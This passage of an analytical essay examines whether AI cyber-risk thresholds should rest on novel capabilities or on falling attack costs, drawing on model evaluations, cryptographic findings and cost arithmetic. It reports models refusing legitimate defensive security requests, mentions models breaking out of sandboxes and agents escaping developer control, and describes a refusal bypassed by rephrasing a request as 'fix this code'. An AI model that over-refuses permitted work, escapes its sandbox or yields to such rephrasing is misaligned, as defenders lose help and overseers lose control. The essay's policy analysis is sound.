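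This is strong evidence that Astra can find new flaws and combine them into new chains. OpenAI also tested the model on long attack scenarios, but none of its published tests measures how original a plan is. The finding seems to rest on the first condition. OpenAI explains the finding by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems", which closely matches that condition.

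### Hardened by whose standard?

Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got what looks like the opposite result. It set 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

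The two results can both be true, because OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's experts realised that the first browser build was missing protections only after Astra had broken into it. If specialists can misjudge a build in their own laboratory, an outside reader probably can't tell from a summary how well defended a target was.

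"Critical system" is just as vague. A browser runs on billions of devices, but a flaw in one does not cut off a water supply. A hospital's imaging server might matter more to patients and have almost no defences. OpenAI also has to decide how many systems count as "many". Its experts tested two products, although the other tests add more than a dozen targets. Calling Astra Critical was a sensible precaution on this evidence, but another company could have applied the same wording to the same results and kept the model one level lower.

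### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software. More than 99% of Mythos Preview's discoveries had no patch at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could examine only a tiny share.

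Anthropic's main worry, according to Cheng and colleagues, was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into complete chains. The number of flaws concerned the company less. The important step for Anthropic was therefore from the first level of novelty to the second.

Anthropic's later safeguards follow the same line. In September 2026 it released one model as Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as its strongest yet at cyber tasks overall, but the safeguards on Fable 5.1 allow anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. Developers need to do this to fix their own programs, and a rule that treated every new flaw as a dangerous capability would have stopped them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,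 Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that version 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws.

### Flaws in the mathematics

Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it. Most cryptographic flaws are programmers' mistakes, which a patch can fix. A flaw in the underlying mathematics is more serious because it affects even programs that use the method correctly, and users may have to replace the method.

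In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two mathematical results from Mythos Preview. The first concerns HAWK, a way of signing digital messages that is a candidate for a future US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years before Mythos Preview found, in about 60 hours, an attack that cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody has deployed HAWK yet.

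The second result concerns AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to judge how safe the full version is. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would have to get about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, and it does not work on the full ten rounds.

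Both attacks were new, but neither is clearly a new class of attack. Mathematicians had already proved that one kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to break, and the model found such a symmetry. The AES attack improves a technique that researchers had been refining for years. Both attacks are more novel than another memory bug in Windows, but less novel than something like Spectre.

They also show how easily a test can miss this kind of ability if the evaluator stops too early. In early runs on AES, the model reported that there was nothing to find in such a thoroughly studied cipher. After the researcher sent one message telling it that it was giving up too easily, it found new ideas for attacking six rounds. The researcher then asked for seven rounds and sent three more messages, mostly to insist on original research, before the model found the attack described above.

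Successes can also be hard to confirm. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. That doesn't work for a claimed speed-up of an attack that remains impossible to run in practice. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

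### The December disclosures

The cryptography in these July results was either not in use or deliberately weakened. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

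Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence for speculation that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA told operators of its most sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that its guidance does not describe any of them as broken or weakened.

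Part of the confusion came from theoretical weaknesses in lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published a few days earlier. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say the secret findings are unrelated to this work and do not affect those standards. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. So the advice is to leave the older methods sooner, even though its published work has left Anthropic with slightly less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind some of the replacements.

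The secret findings might be a new class of attack or a faster version of a known one, like the attack on HAWK. Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or revealed whether the findings weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). A practical attack on a widely used standard would endanger well-run organisations as much as careless ones, since no patch to a single program would remove it. It could also expose data encrypted in the past. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

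### Has AI invented a strategy?

There is no clear public case of an AI devising a strategy that defenders had never seen. In the 2025 espionage campaign, AI did most of the tactical work, but people ran the operation. Cairn's agents chose their own route into the university's server and changed their approach when known techniques failed, as any competent intruder would. The head of the NCSC does not expect AI to invent new kinds of attack.

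The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI cannot carry out a new kind of attack, because originality is hard to recognise. To call a strategy new, an evaluator has to compare it with everything attackers have done before, much of which is unpublished. Investigators also tend to see fragments of an operation and match them with patterns they know.

Lower costs may also lead to a new strategy if they let attackers tailor attacks to far more victims than before. The hacker who targeted 1,200 online shops had agents work on each one individually for hours, at about $4 per shop. Each step may have been familiar, but no small group could have afforded the whole operation a few years earlier. Whether to call that a new strategy or a cheaper version of an old one is largely a matter of wording.

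### What a new flaw costs

The security company Xint measured how much it cost AI models to find one serious flaw in V8 that was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model of an earlier period ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

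The cost fell tenfold in about two months, from $43 to $4.24. The $350 run failed, so it doesn't count as a price, and Xint gives two conflicting dates for it, May and eight months before the last run. Xint also sells tools for finding vulnerabilities. More importantly, it knew that the flaw was there. An attacker doesn't know where to look, so a fair price has to include the searches that find nothing, as the OpenBSD figure did.

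No independent group has published a repeat of Xint's test, but other figures give a rough range of costs. In the 2025 study of little-used browser extensions, the model cost about $14 per confirmed flaw, or $90 per severe one, excluding the cost of human checking. The search of OpenBSD, which is much better defended, cost up to $1,000 per finding. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success across its tests was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. These figures are consistent in direction, but the price depends heavily on the target.

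If finding new flaws gets cheaper, a novel attack could become better value than a known one. Suppose an attacker wants to reach 1,000 companies that use the same program. An exploit for a publicly known flaw costs $2,000 to write, about the price of the Windows exploits described earlier, but works only on the 300 companies that have not installed the patch. To use a new flaw, the attacker has to search 100 parts of the program at $4.24 each and pay another $2,000 for the exploit, a total of $2,424.

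| | Total cost | Vulnerable companies | Cost per vulnerable company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | $2,000 | 300 | $6.67 |
| New flaw | $2,424 | 1,000 | $2.42 |

The new flaw adds about a fifth to the total cost but cuts the cost per vulnerable company by almost two thirds. The example's assumptions favor the attacker, because a patch shows where a known flaw is and often how to exploit it, while an exploit for a new flaw may take more work. Astra's effort against the browser suggests that well-defended software still costs far more to attack. But the calculation shows that when discovery is cheap, most of the remaining cost is in writing the exploit, which both kinds of attack require.

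### How many attacks use zero-days?

Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known. They consider n-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because the patch points attackers to the flaw. WannaCry and the Equifax breach both exploited flaws that already had patches.

The exact share of attacks that use zero-days is hard to find, because investigators more often count flaws than attacks. Google counted about 60 to 100 zero-days that attackers were known to have used in each year from 2022 to 2024. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found that about a quarter of the flaws newly seen in attacks in 2024 had been exploited on or before the day they became public. Zero-days probably account for a much smaller share of attacks, because attackers tend to save them for a few valuable targets, while thousands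 of criminals may use the same known flaw for years. However, some zero-day attacks may go uncounted, because victims often never learn how an intruder got in, and an unknown flaw is the hardest cause to identify.

Mythos Preview found far more zero-days in a few weeks than attackers are known to have used in any of those years. If attackers gain similar models, a shortage of new flaws will no longer explain why most attacks use old ones. Attackers may still prefer old flaws when these work well enough, as the research on "work-averse" attackers suggests. Such models would also make stolen source code more useful. Google's review of the zero-days exploited in 2025 describes a spying campaign, linked to China, whose targets may have included software companies' code. The spies could search any code they stole for new flaws and then attack the companies' customers.

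### Where cost and novelty still come apart

The bulk model imagined earlier, which never finds a new flaw, is becoming less plausible. Astra found two zero-days in a test of known flaws, and Cairn's agents found one when nothing else worked. An AI that can exploit known flaws reliably and cheaply will probably find new ones too, so a rule that counts any zero-day as novel would cover most of the models that worry supporters of the cost position. It would also cover models that mainly help programmers check their own work.

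Cryptographers have never separated new attacks from more efficient ones. Anyone can in principle break a cipher by trying every key, so a new attack matters only if it needs much less work. The discovery about HAWK was previously unknown, and it matters only because it cuts the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

The criteria still give different answers in extreme cases. A secret mathematical weakness would be novel and might threaten organisations that have installed every patch, but it might cost $100,000 to find, as each of the July results did. A model that only repeats old break-ins against small firms for $4 each is cheap but not novel, and it threatens no one whose software is up to date.

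OpenAI considered both new kinds of attack and easier attacks when it assessed Astra. It classified the model under a threshold about zero-days and novel strategies. To design the safeguards, it then imagined three disasters: a self-spreading exploit, an attack on industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at financial institutions. For each one, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need.

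## Should only new capabilities count?

OpenAI took lower costs into account when it designed Astra's safeguards, but people disagree about whether lower costs alone should be enough to require them.

Few people explicitly defend a rule that counts only new capabilities, though Amazon's threshold comes close to one. Many of the arguments for such a rule come from security experts who were objecting to a particular restriction or warning.

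### Keeping the strictest rules for the gravest harms

Companies wrote their frameworks to prevent disasters. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as a way to manage "severe or extreme" risks, and OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If the frameworks covered every tool that speeds up cyberattacks on small firms, evaluators might spend much of their time on harms that police, insurers and ordinary abuse teams already handle.

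But an attack can be grave without being new. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage with a leaked exploit and an existing password tool. If a framework is meant for the gravest harms, there is therefore reason to assess how much damage a model could do, whether or not the method is new.

Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley list an "overfocus on novel capabilities and threats" first among the weaknesses of the industry's thresholds. Their example is Meta's threshold for a fully automated break-in at a fully patched company. In January 2026 they considered such a break-in unlikely because it depended on several further advances. They argue that a company watching for such events can miss how AI is changing attackers' everyday methods, and that these gradual changes could also dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They want developers to break each threshold into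 parts, track the parts together and connect them to several possible attacks, though they don't propose ignoring novelty.

Their example was soon out of date. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the attack on AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, although nobody was defending the network. Attacks on well-protected companies now look plausible enough to deserve the attention they get, but common attacks may still deserve more attention than they get.

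In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's framework for covering only threats that somebody has identified in advance and that pass every one of its tests, including that the harm is severe, measurable and "net new". A slow build-up of cheap attacks could do great damage and still fail one of these tests.

### Known attacks have known defences

Companies can install patches only for known flaws. It therefore seems sensible to counter cheap, known attacks with better defence and to restrict models only when they enable attacks that defenders can't prepare for.

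In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed experts who make similar arguments about AI agents that escape their developers' control. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes these incidents seriously, but thinks businesses should focus on hardening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommends monitoring agents, limiting what they may do and looking for unusual behaviour. These controls would mean giving up some capability and speed, which Hartman calls a familiar problem in cybersecurity.

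The obvious reply is that many organisations don't use the defences they know about. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) points out that security professionals have been giving the Five Eyes agencies' advice for years, if not decades, and that it came up at a US Senate hearing in 1998. Organisations that have ignored it for 28 years may not follow it now just because it has become more urgent. According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, systems change so quickly that companies apply protections inconsistently or let them lapse. Irregular has a business interest in the subject, but its explanation fits Equifax, which had an outdated mailing list and an expired certificate.

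Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan also expect some technologies to get patches later than others. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they think the result may be "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up.

Known and unknown attacks also aren't so different for defenders. Irregular recommends designing systems so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. This works whether the intruder used an old flaw or a zero-day, because much of what follows the break-in is familiar either way. If good defences are a reason not to count known attacks, they are also a reason to worry less about many new ones.

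The people whose records Equifax held, and the patients whose appointments the NHS cancelled during WannaCry, had no say in when anyone installed a patch, though some people may feel that a company that left a flaw unpatched for months has itself to blame.

### Would a cost rule catch every good model?

Schneier compares hacking with medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without also learning how to poison. In the same way, a model that reads code well and fixes mistakes by itself will make attacks cheaper, even if its developer only wanted it to program well.

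Anthropic's tests support this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the company checked how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security work, found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. If lower costs were enough to require safeguards, nearly every strong coding model might need them.

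A novelty rule has almost the same problem, because programmers also need to find unknown flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 such flaws in open-source software before Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview. A novelty rule would have to cover only some new flaws to avoid applying to most good models, just as a cost rule would have to cover only some savings.

Developers can also add safeguards without keeping a model off the market. Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 that anyone can use, blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and sends blocked security requests to the older Opus 4.8. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends this general approach, called differential access, to give defenders an advantage.

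### False alarms

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) traces the order to a test by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 refused to review some open-source code for security issues, but revealed flaws when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". According to the news site DIGIT, Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any such trick.

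Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), in which Stamos warned of a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". By September, Anthropic was offering a newer version of Fable to everyone.

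If Anthropic's account is right, this was the kind of false alarm that critics of a cost rule fear. But a careful cost rule would not have produced it, because if other public models found the same flaws just as easily, Fable 5 had not made finding them any cheaper. The case is better evidence against acting on one demonstration without comparing other models than against a cost rule.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms directly, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening systems, one of the most useful things a defender can do. It was also higher when students mentioned that they had permission (21.8%,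 compared with 11.6% for the rest), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

These figures are out of date, and none of the requests came from attackers, so the figures don't show what the refusals prevented. Newer safeguards seem more precise. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than version 5.1, released two months earlier, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

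### Can criminals use another model?

Schneier expects companies' restrictions to fail in the long term because people will share unrestricted models they can run themselves. If so, safeguards will mainly hold back people who obey the rules. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

Schneier exaggerates when he calls the alternatives "just as good" as the leading companies' models. The downloadable Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps of the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network than the best US models did. NCSC expects downloadable models to match the latest Astra models during 2027, so restrictions may delay wider access to that level of capability by up to a year.

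The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says each new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in the latest search, so a year's head start isn't enough for defenders to find every flaw.

Besides, criminals who can wait for a free model that repeats old attacks can also wait for one that finds zero-days. The fact that they can wait is therefore an argument against safeguards in general, and no special reason to ignore cost. Jackson and colleagues see another danger in comparing each new model only with earlier AI. If every developer can point to models already available, growing risks may come to seem normal.

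### Is novelty easier to recognise?

An evaluator can check whether an AI has found a new flaw by running the exploit and looking for earlier reports of the flaw. It is harder to check whether AI has made attacks cheaper, because that depends on wages, failed attempts and what attackers would otherwise have done. The Frontier Model Forum calls the discovery of zero-days a notable jump from exploiting known weaknesses. A clear marker like this is harder for a company to explain away than an estimate of lower costs.

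The new-capability standard is clear only for individual flaws, though. Evaluators still have to decide whether a target was hardened or a strategy was original, and they may focus on whatever is easiest to observe. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends judging models by their capabilities because real-world risk is so hard to assess, but it lists the cost of adopting a capability as one factor in that risk. A test of capability alone will therefore mislead evaluators when cost falls and capability stays the same.

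### Adding up small harms

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether to add up a model's uplift across many novices. The choice can determine whether the model seems dangerous at all.

Suppose 100,000 novices each try to break into a small firm, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. If a break-in costs the firm $50,000, the model adds only $1,000 of expected damage per novice. But together the novices carry out 2,000 more break-ins and do $100 million more damage.

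An ordinary trial would probably miss this. With 100 people in each group, evaluators could expect one success without the model and three with it, a difference that might easily be due to chance. They would need roughly 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A company that relies on small trials could therefore find no meaningful uplift in a model that does a lot of harm overall.

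But cumulative harm requires many people who want to attack and still have targets left. After Mirai's code became public, the new operators mostly fought over the same devices. Small losses also don't easily add up to the highest thresholds. At $50,000 each, it would take four million break-ins to do $200 billion of damage, the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks already focus on unskilled attackers and include little about highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

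Meta's threshold for mass fraud shows that a company can write a rule for cumulative harm. The threshold concerns widespread economic damage, which can consist of many small losses.

### Can more of the same become something new?

In a 2021 report quoted in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us*, Schneier predicted that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses with unprecedented speed, scale and scope. He called this "a difference in kind" and "not just a difference in degree."

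Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that an AI agent only has to excel at one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, rather than be better than people at everything. They add that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to patch a flaw after it becomes public, a change that affects them even if each attack is ordinary.

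Schneier argues in a 2026 essay that AI changes who the attackers are, because it lets people hack without the skill and training that hacking used to take. Long training in dangerous skills usually teaches a profession's ethics too, which he thinks is why murderous doctors are so rare. The argument is more convincing for medicine than for hacking, where many people are self-taught and criminals and governments employ plenty of experts. Hackers have also been able to use other people's tools since the 1990s, and long-run estimates of cybercrime show little sign of a surge.

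An increase in attacks becomes a difference in kind when something that used to work stops working, for example when incidents arrive faster than responders can close them. If ten times as many attacks do ten times as much damage, the difference is one of degree, however bad the damage is. OpenAI describes Critical capabilities in general as ones that could create a "qualitatively new threat vector", and volume alone might do that. However, its specific conditions for cyber require zero-days or novel strategies.

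Schneier thinks scale matters, but he expects restrictions on AI models to fail and doesn't conclude that companies should impose them. He puts his hopes in AI for defence instead. People can therefore agree with him about scale and still oppose safeguards triggered by it.

### Would waiting for novelty be too late?

Models can improve faster than a company can build safeguards. On one capture-the-flag test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. A company that starts building safeguards only when a model finds its first important zero-day may not be ready for the next one.

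Criminals may also use models to do harm with known techniques long before a model finds new ones. In early 2025, one criminal used an Anthropic model to extort 17 organisations, more than a year before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

Supporters of a novelty rule can reply that it also allows early action. OpenAI took precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before it was sure either model had reached the threshold. Several frameworks have lower levels that require some action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Anthropic discovered the extortion campaign by watching for misuse, which a company can do however it defines its thresholds.

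Anyone who wants to act before there is proof still has to explain how the harm would happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would keep control of the machines or escape the police.

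### Facts and values

Much of the dispute depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, a factual question with no general answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. The arguments include that an attacker needs only one success and that defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn found 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict and concluded that it would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

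Researchers can answer narrower questions, such as how far downloadable models lag behind the most capable ones, how quickly small firms install patches and how often safeguards block legitimate work. Better answers would probably reduce the disagreement between the two sides.

They would not settle whether a thousand small losses are as bad as one large one. Suppose 1,000 small firms each lose $50,000, half their savings, while one big company loses the same total, $50 million, which is a twentieth of its savings. Someone who cares most about hardship will think the small losses are worse, since some of those firms will close. Someone who cares most about disasters from which society might not recover will worry more about a small chance of losing $200 billion than about either case. OpenAI's high bar for severe harm fits the second view.

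Who should bear the losses from false alarms is also partly a question of values. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. A safeguard blocks 90 of the criminals but also 10% of everyone else, or 9,990 people. If each of those 9,990 people loses an hour worth $60, the total cost is about $600,000, or $6,700 per blocked criminal. If four in five of the blocked criminals switch to another model, the safeguard stops only 18, and the cost per criminal stopped rises to $33,300. Wrongly blocking 60% fewer people would lower that to $13,300.

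A criminal who would have broken into 100 companies might well have done more damage than that, so the safeguard could be worthwhile overall. But the people who lose the hour are mostly defenders, while the potential victims who benefit lose no time and will never know they were protected. An hour's delay in the middle of an attack can also cost a defender far more than $60. Verified access takes some of the burden off defenders, though a large security company can probably get approved more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. The developer could bear more of the cost, for instance by paying staff to review blocked requests quickly.

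## Can a threshold be set on the fall in cost?

Anyone who wants cheaper attacks to trigger safeguards has to decide how much cheaper. The simplest rule is a ratio, such as "the model makes attacks ten times cheaper". OpenAI and Google each tried a ratio and dropped it, but Magic, an AI coding company, still had one in January 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues. Its threshold is met when a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

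A ratio looks precise, but evaluators can take the same test results and end up on opposite sides of it.

### The part that stays expensive

Suppose an attack costs $10,000, and $8,000 of that pays for work that AI can automate. If a model makes this work 100 times cheaper, it costs $80, but the attacker still has to pay the other $2,000. The total is then $2,080, so the attack is only 4.8 times cheaper.

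If AI makes a share *s* of the cost *k* times cheaper, the whole attack becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

This factor can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), however large *k* gets. If AI automates tasks that make up 80% of the cost, the total cost can fall at most fivefold, even if the AI is free. A tenfold fall requires AI to reduce the cost of tasks that make up at least 90% of the original total.

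If the model also halves the other $2,000, perhaps by helping the attacker negotiate with victims, the total is $1,080, a 9.3-fold fall that just misses the threshold. If the model had cut that part to $920 instead of $1,000, the fall would have been exactly tenfold. Whether the model meets the threshold therefore depends on an $80 difference in the part of the attack that evaluators are least likely to have tested.

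Nobody can estimate these costs that accurately. When Rodriguez and colleagues asked Google's security experts to price 13 famous attacks, they requested ranges because single figures would have been too specific. Only seven of the attacks got full estimates from two experts. Based on the survey's average cost shares, AI would have to make five of the seven stages of an attack free to cut the total cost tenfold. Making the four most expensive stages free would cut it only 5.6-fold.

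Magic's wording partly avoids this problem, because a tenfold fall in the cost of one step, discovering zero-days, is enough to cross its threshold. If discovery accounts for $3,000 of a $10,000 attack, a model that does it for $300 qualifies, though the attack still costs $7,300. The cost of a single step is much easier to measure than that of a whole attack. But it is a poor guide to the number of attacks unless that step is the bottleneck, so a company would first have to work out where in an attack AI would help most, as the Frontier Model Forum advises.

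### Ten times cheaper than what?

Suppose a company releases five models in a row, and each cuts the cost of the $10,000 attack by a further factor of 1.6. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor and acts only when the cost has at least halved, it never acts. But together the five models cut the cost by a factor of about 10.5 (1.6⁵), to about $950. The table compares the fifth model with four baselines.

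| Baseline | Cost of the attack with the baseline | Fall in cost with the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people without AI | $10,000 | 10.5-fold |
| Tools of a fixed year (here, the year of the second model) | $3,906 | 4.1-fold |
| The company's previous model | $1,526 | 1.6-fold |
| A rival's model that anyone can use | $1,000 | 1.05-fold |

The fifth model crosses a tenfold threshold under one baseline and a twofold threshold under two.

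All four baselines appear in the literature on **marginal risk**, which is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk with a chosen baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for cyberattacks, because many would happen without AI.

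The best argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that it predicts what restricting the model would achieve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap elsewhere. In the example, withholding the fifth model would raise attackers' costs by $50 per attack.

That conclusion holds only if attackers would use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about it or may find it hard to switch, especially if they would have to run it themselves. The researchers also think that two models would probably help attackers more than either alone. A company also has to know what its rival's model can do, and even its own can be hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether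 the model needed them.

Williams and colleagues describe small increases that add up, like those over the five releases, as a "boiling frog" effect. They compare using rivals as a baseline to an airline asking to lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that such an increase may be permanent, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Once such a model is the baseline, the cost of an attack can't easily go back up.

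Black-market prices provide another baseline. According to Jackson and colleagues, several of Meta's threat scenarios involve AI doing a job for "significantly less" than the same service costs on the black market. The advantage of this baseline is that attackers actually pay these prices. But if criminals adopt AI and pass on the savings, black-market prices fall, and each new model has to be cheaper still to meet the threshold.

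A baseline without AI doesn't change, so a gradual increase still shows up against it, but the baseline gets harder to observe as people stop working without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the baseline instead of observing it. For each of several scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers judge how likely and how harmful the attack would be if AI gave no significant help, and then if every attacker made full use of AI. Another drawback of a fixed baseline is that once attacks have become ten times cheaper, every later model that is at least as good crosses the threshold, even if withholding it would change nothing.

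Companies therefore need one comparison with the world before AI, to see how far costs have fallen in total, and another with the alternatives available now, to see what a restriction would achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use, and recommends that they state which.

### When only the price changes

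*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking follows the same trend, it will halve in about three months and fall to a tenth in about 11. An attack that costs $2,000 in tokens now would then cost about $150 in a year.

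A model can cross a cost threshold without any new capability. Suppose that in January a company releases a model that can write a certain exploit for $2,000, a fifth of what an expert would charge. The company judges this fivefold reduction to be safely below a tenfold threshold. In December it releases a smaller model that is no more capable but can write the same exploit for $150. That is about 67 times less than the expert would charge, so the smaller model crosses the threshold.

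Supporters of the cost position may reply that the rule should work this way, because attackers benefit from a lower price whatever the reason for it. But the rule would then have to cover price cuts as well as new models. The January model could cross the threshold overnight if the company charged less for it, so someone would have to check whether each price cut was safe. Nearly every model that could do the job would also cross before long, so the threshold would no longer help a company decide which models need the most care.

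The falling price of AI matters much less when AI is a small part of an attack's cost. In the attack whose cost fell from $10,000 to $2,080, AI accounts for only $80. If the price of AI fell by another factor of 13, the attacker would save $74, less than 4% of the total.

The rate for cyberattacks could also be quite different. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five tests of mathematics, science and games, and none of hacking. Costs fell 7–10-fold a year for the games and 16–19-fold for mathematics. Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest at the start, 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two mathematics tests. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the first rate and less than nine months at the second. Xint's cost of finding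 a single browser flaw fell faster still, tenfold in about two months.

### Successes, software and wages

Even the cost per success, which includes failed attempts, can mislead on its own. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42, but it refused 91% of the time. It solved every challenge it attempted and spent almost nothing on the rest. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges, at $1.16 per solved challenge. A ranking by cost alone would put GPT-5.6 Sol first, even though it solved only 9%.

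The cost per success also depends on how successes are counted. For those figures, Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three runs through the challenges by the average number that a model solved in one run, which gives $1.16 for GPT-5.5. The model's 117 attempts at individual challenges cost $42.47 in total and about 110 succeeded, so the cost per successful attempt was $0.39. Neither calculation is wrong, but an evaluator who compared one model's $1.16 with another's $0.39 would find a threefold difference that came only from the counting method.

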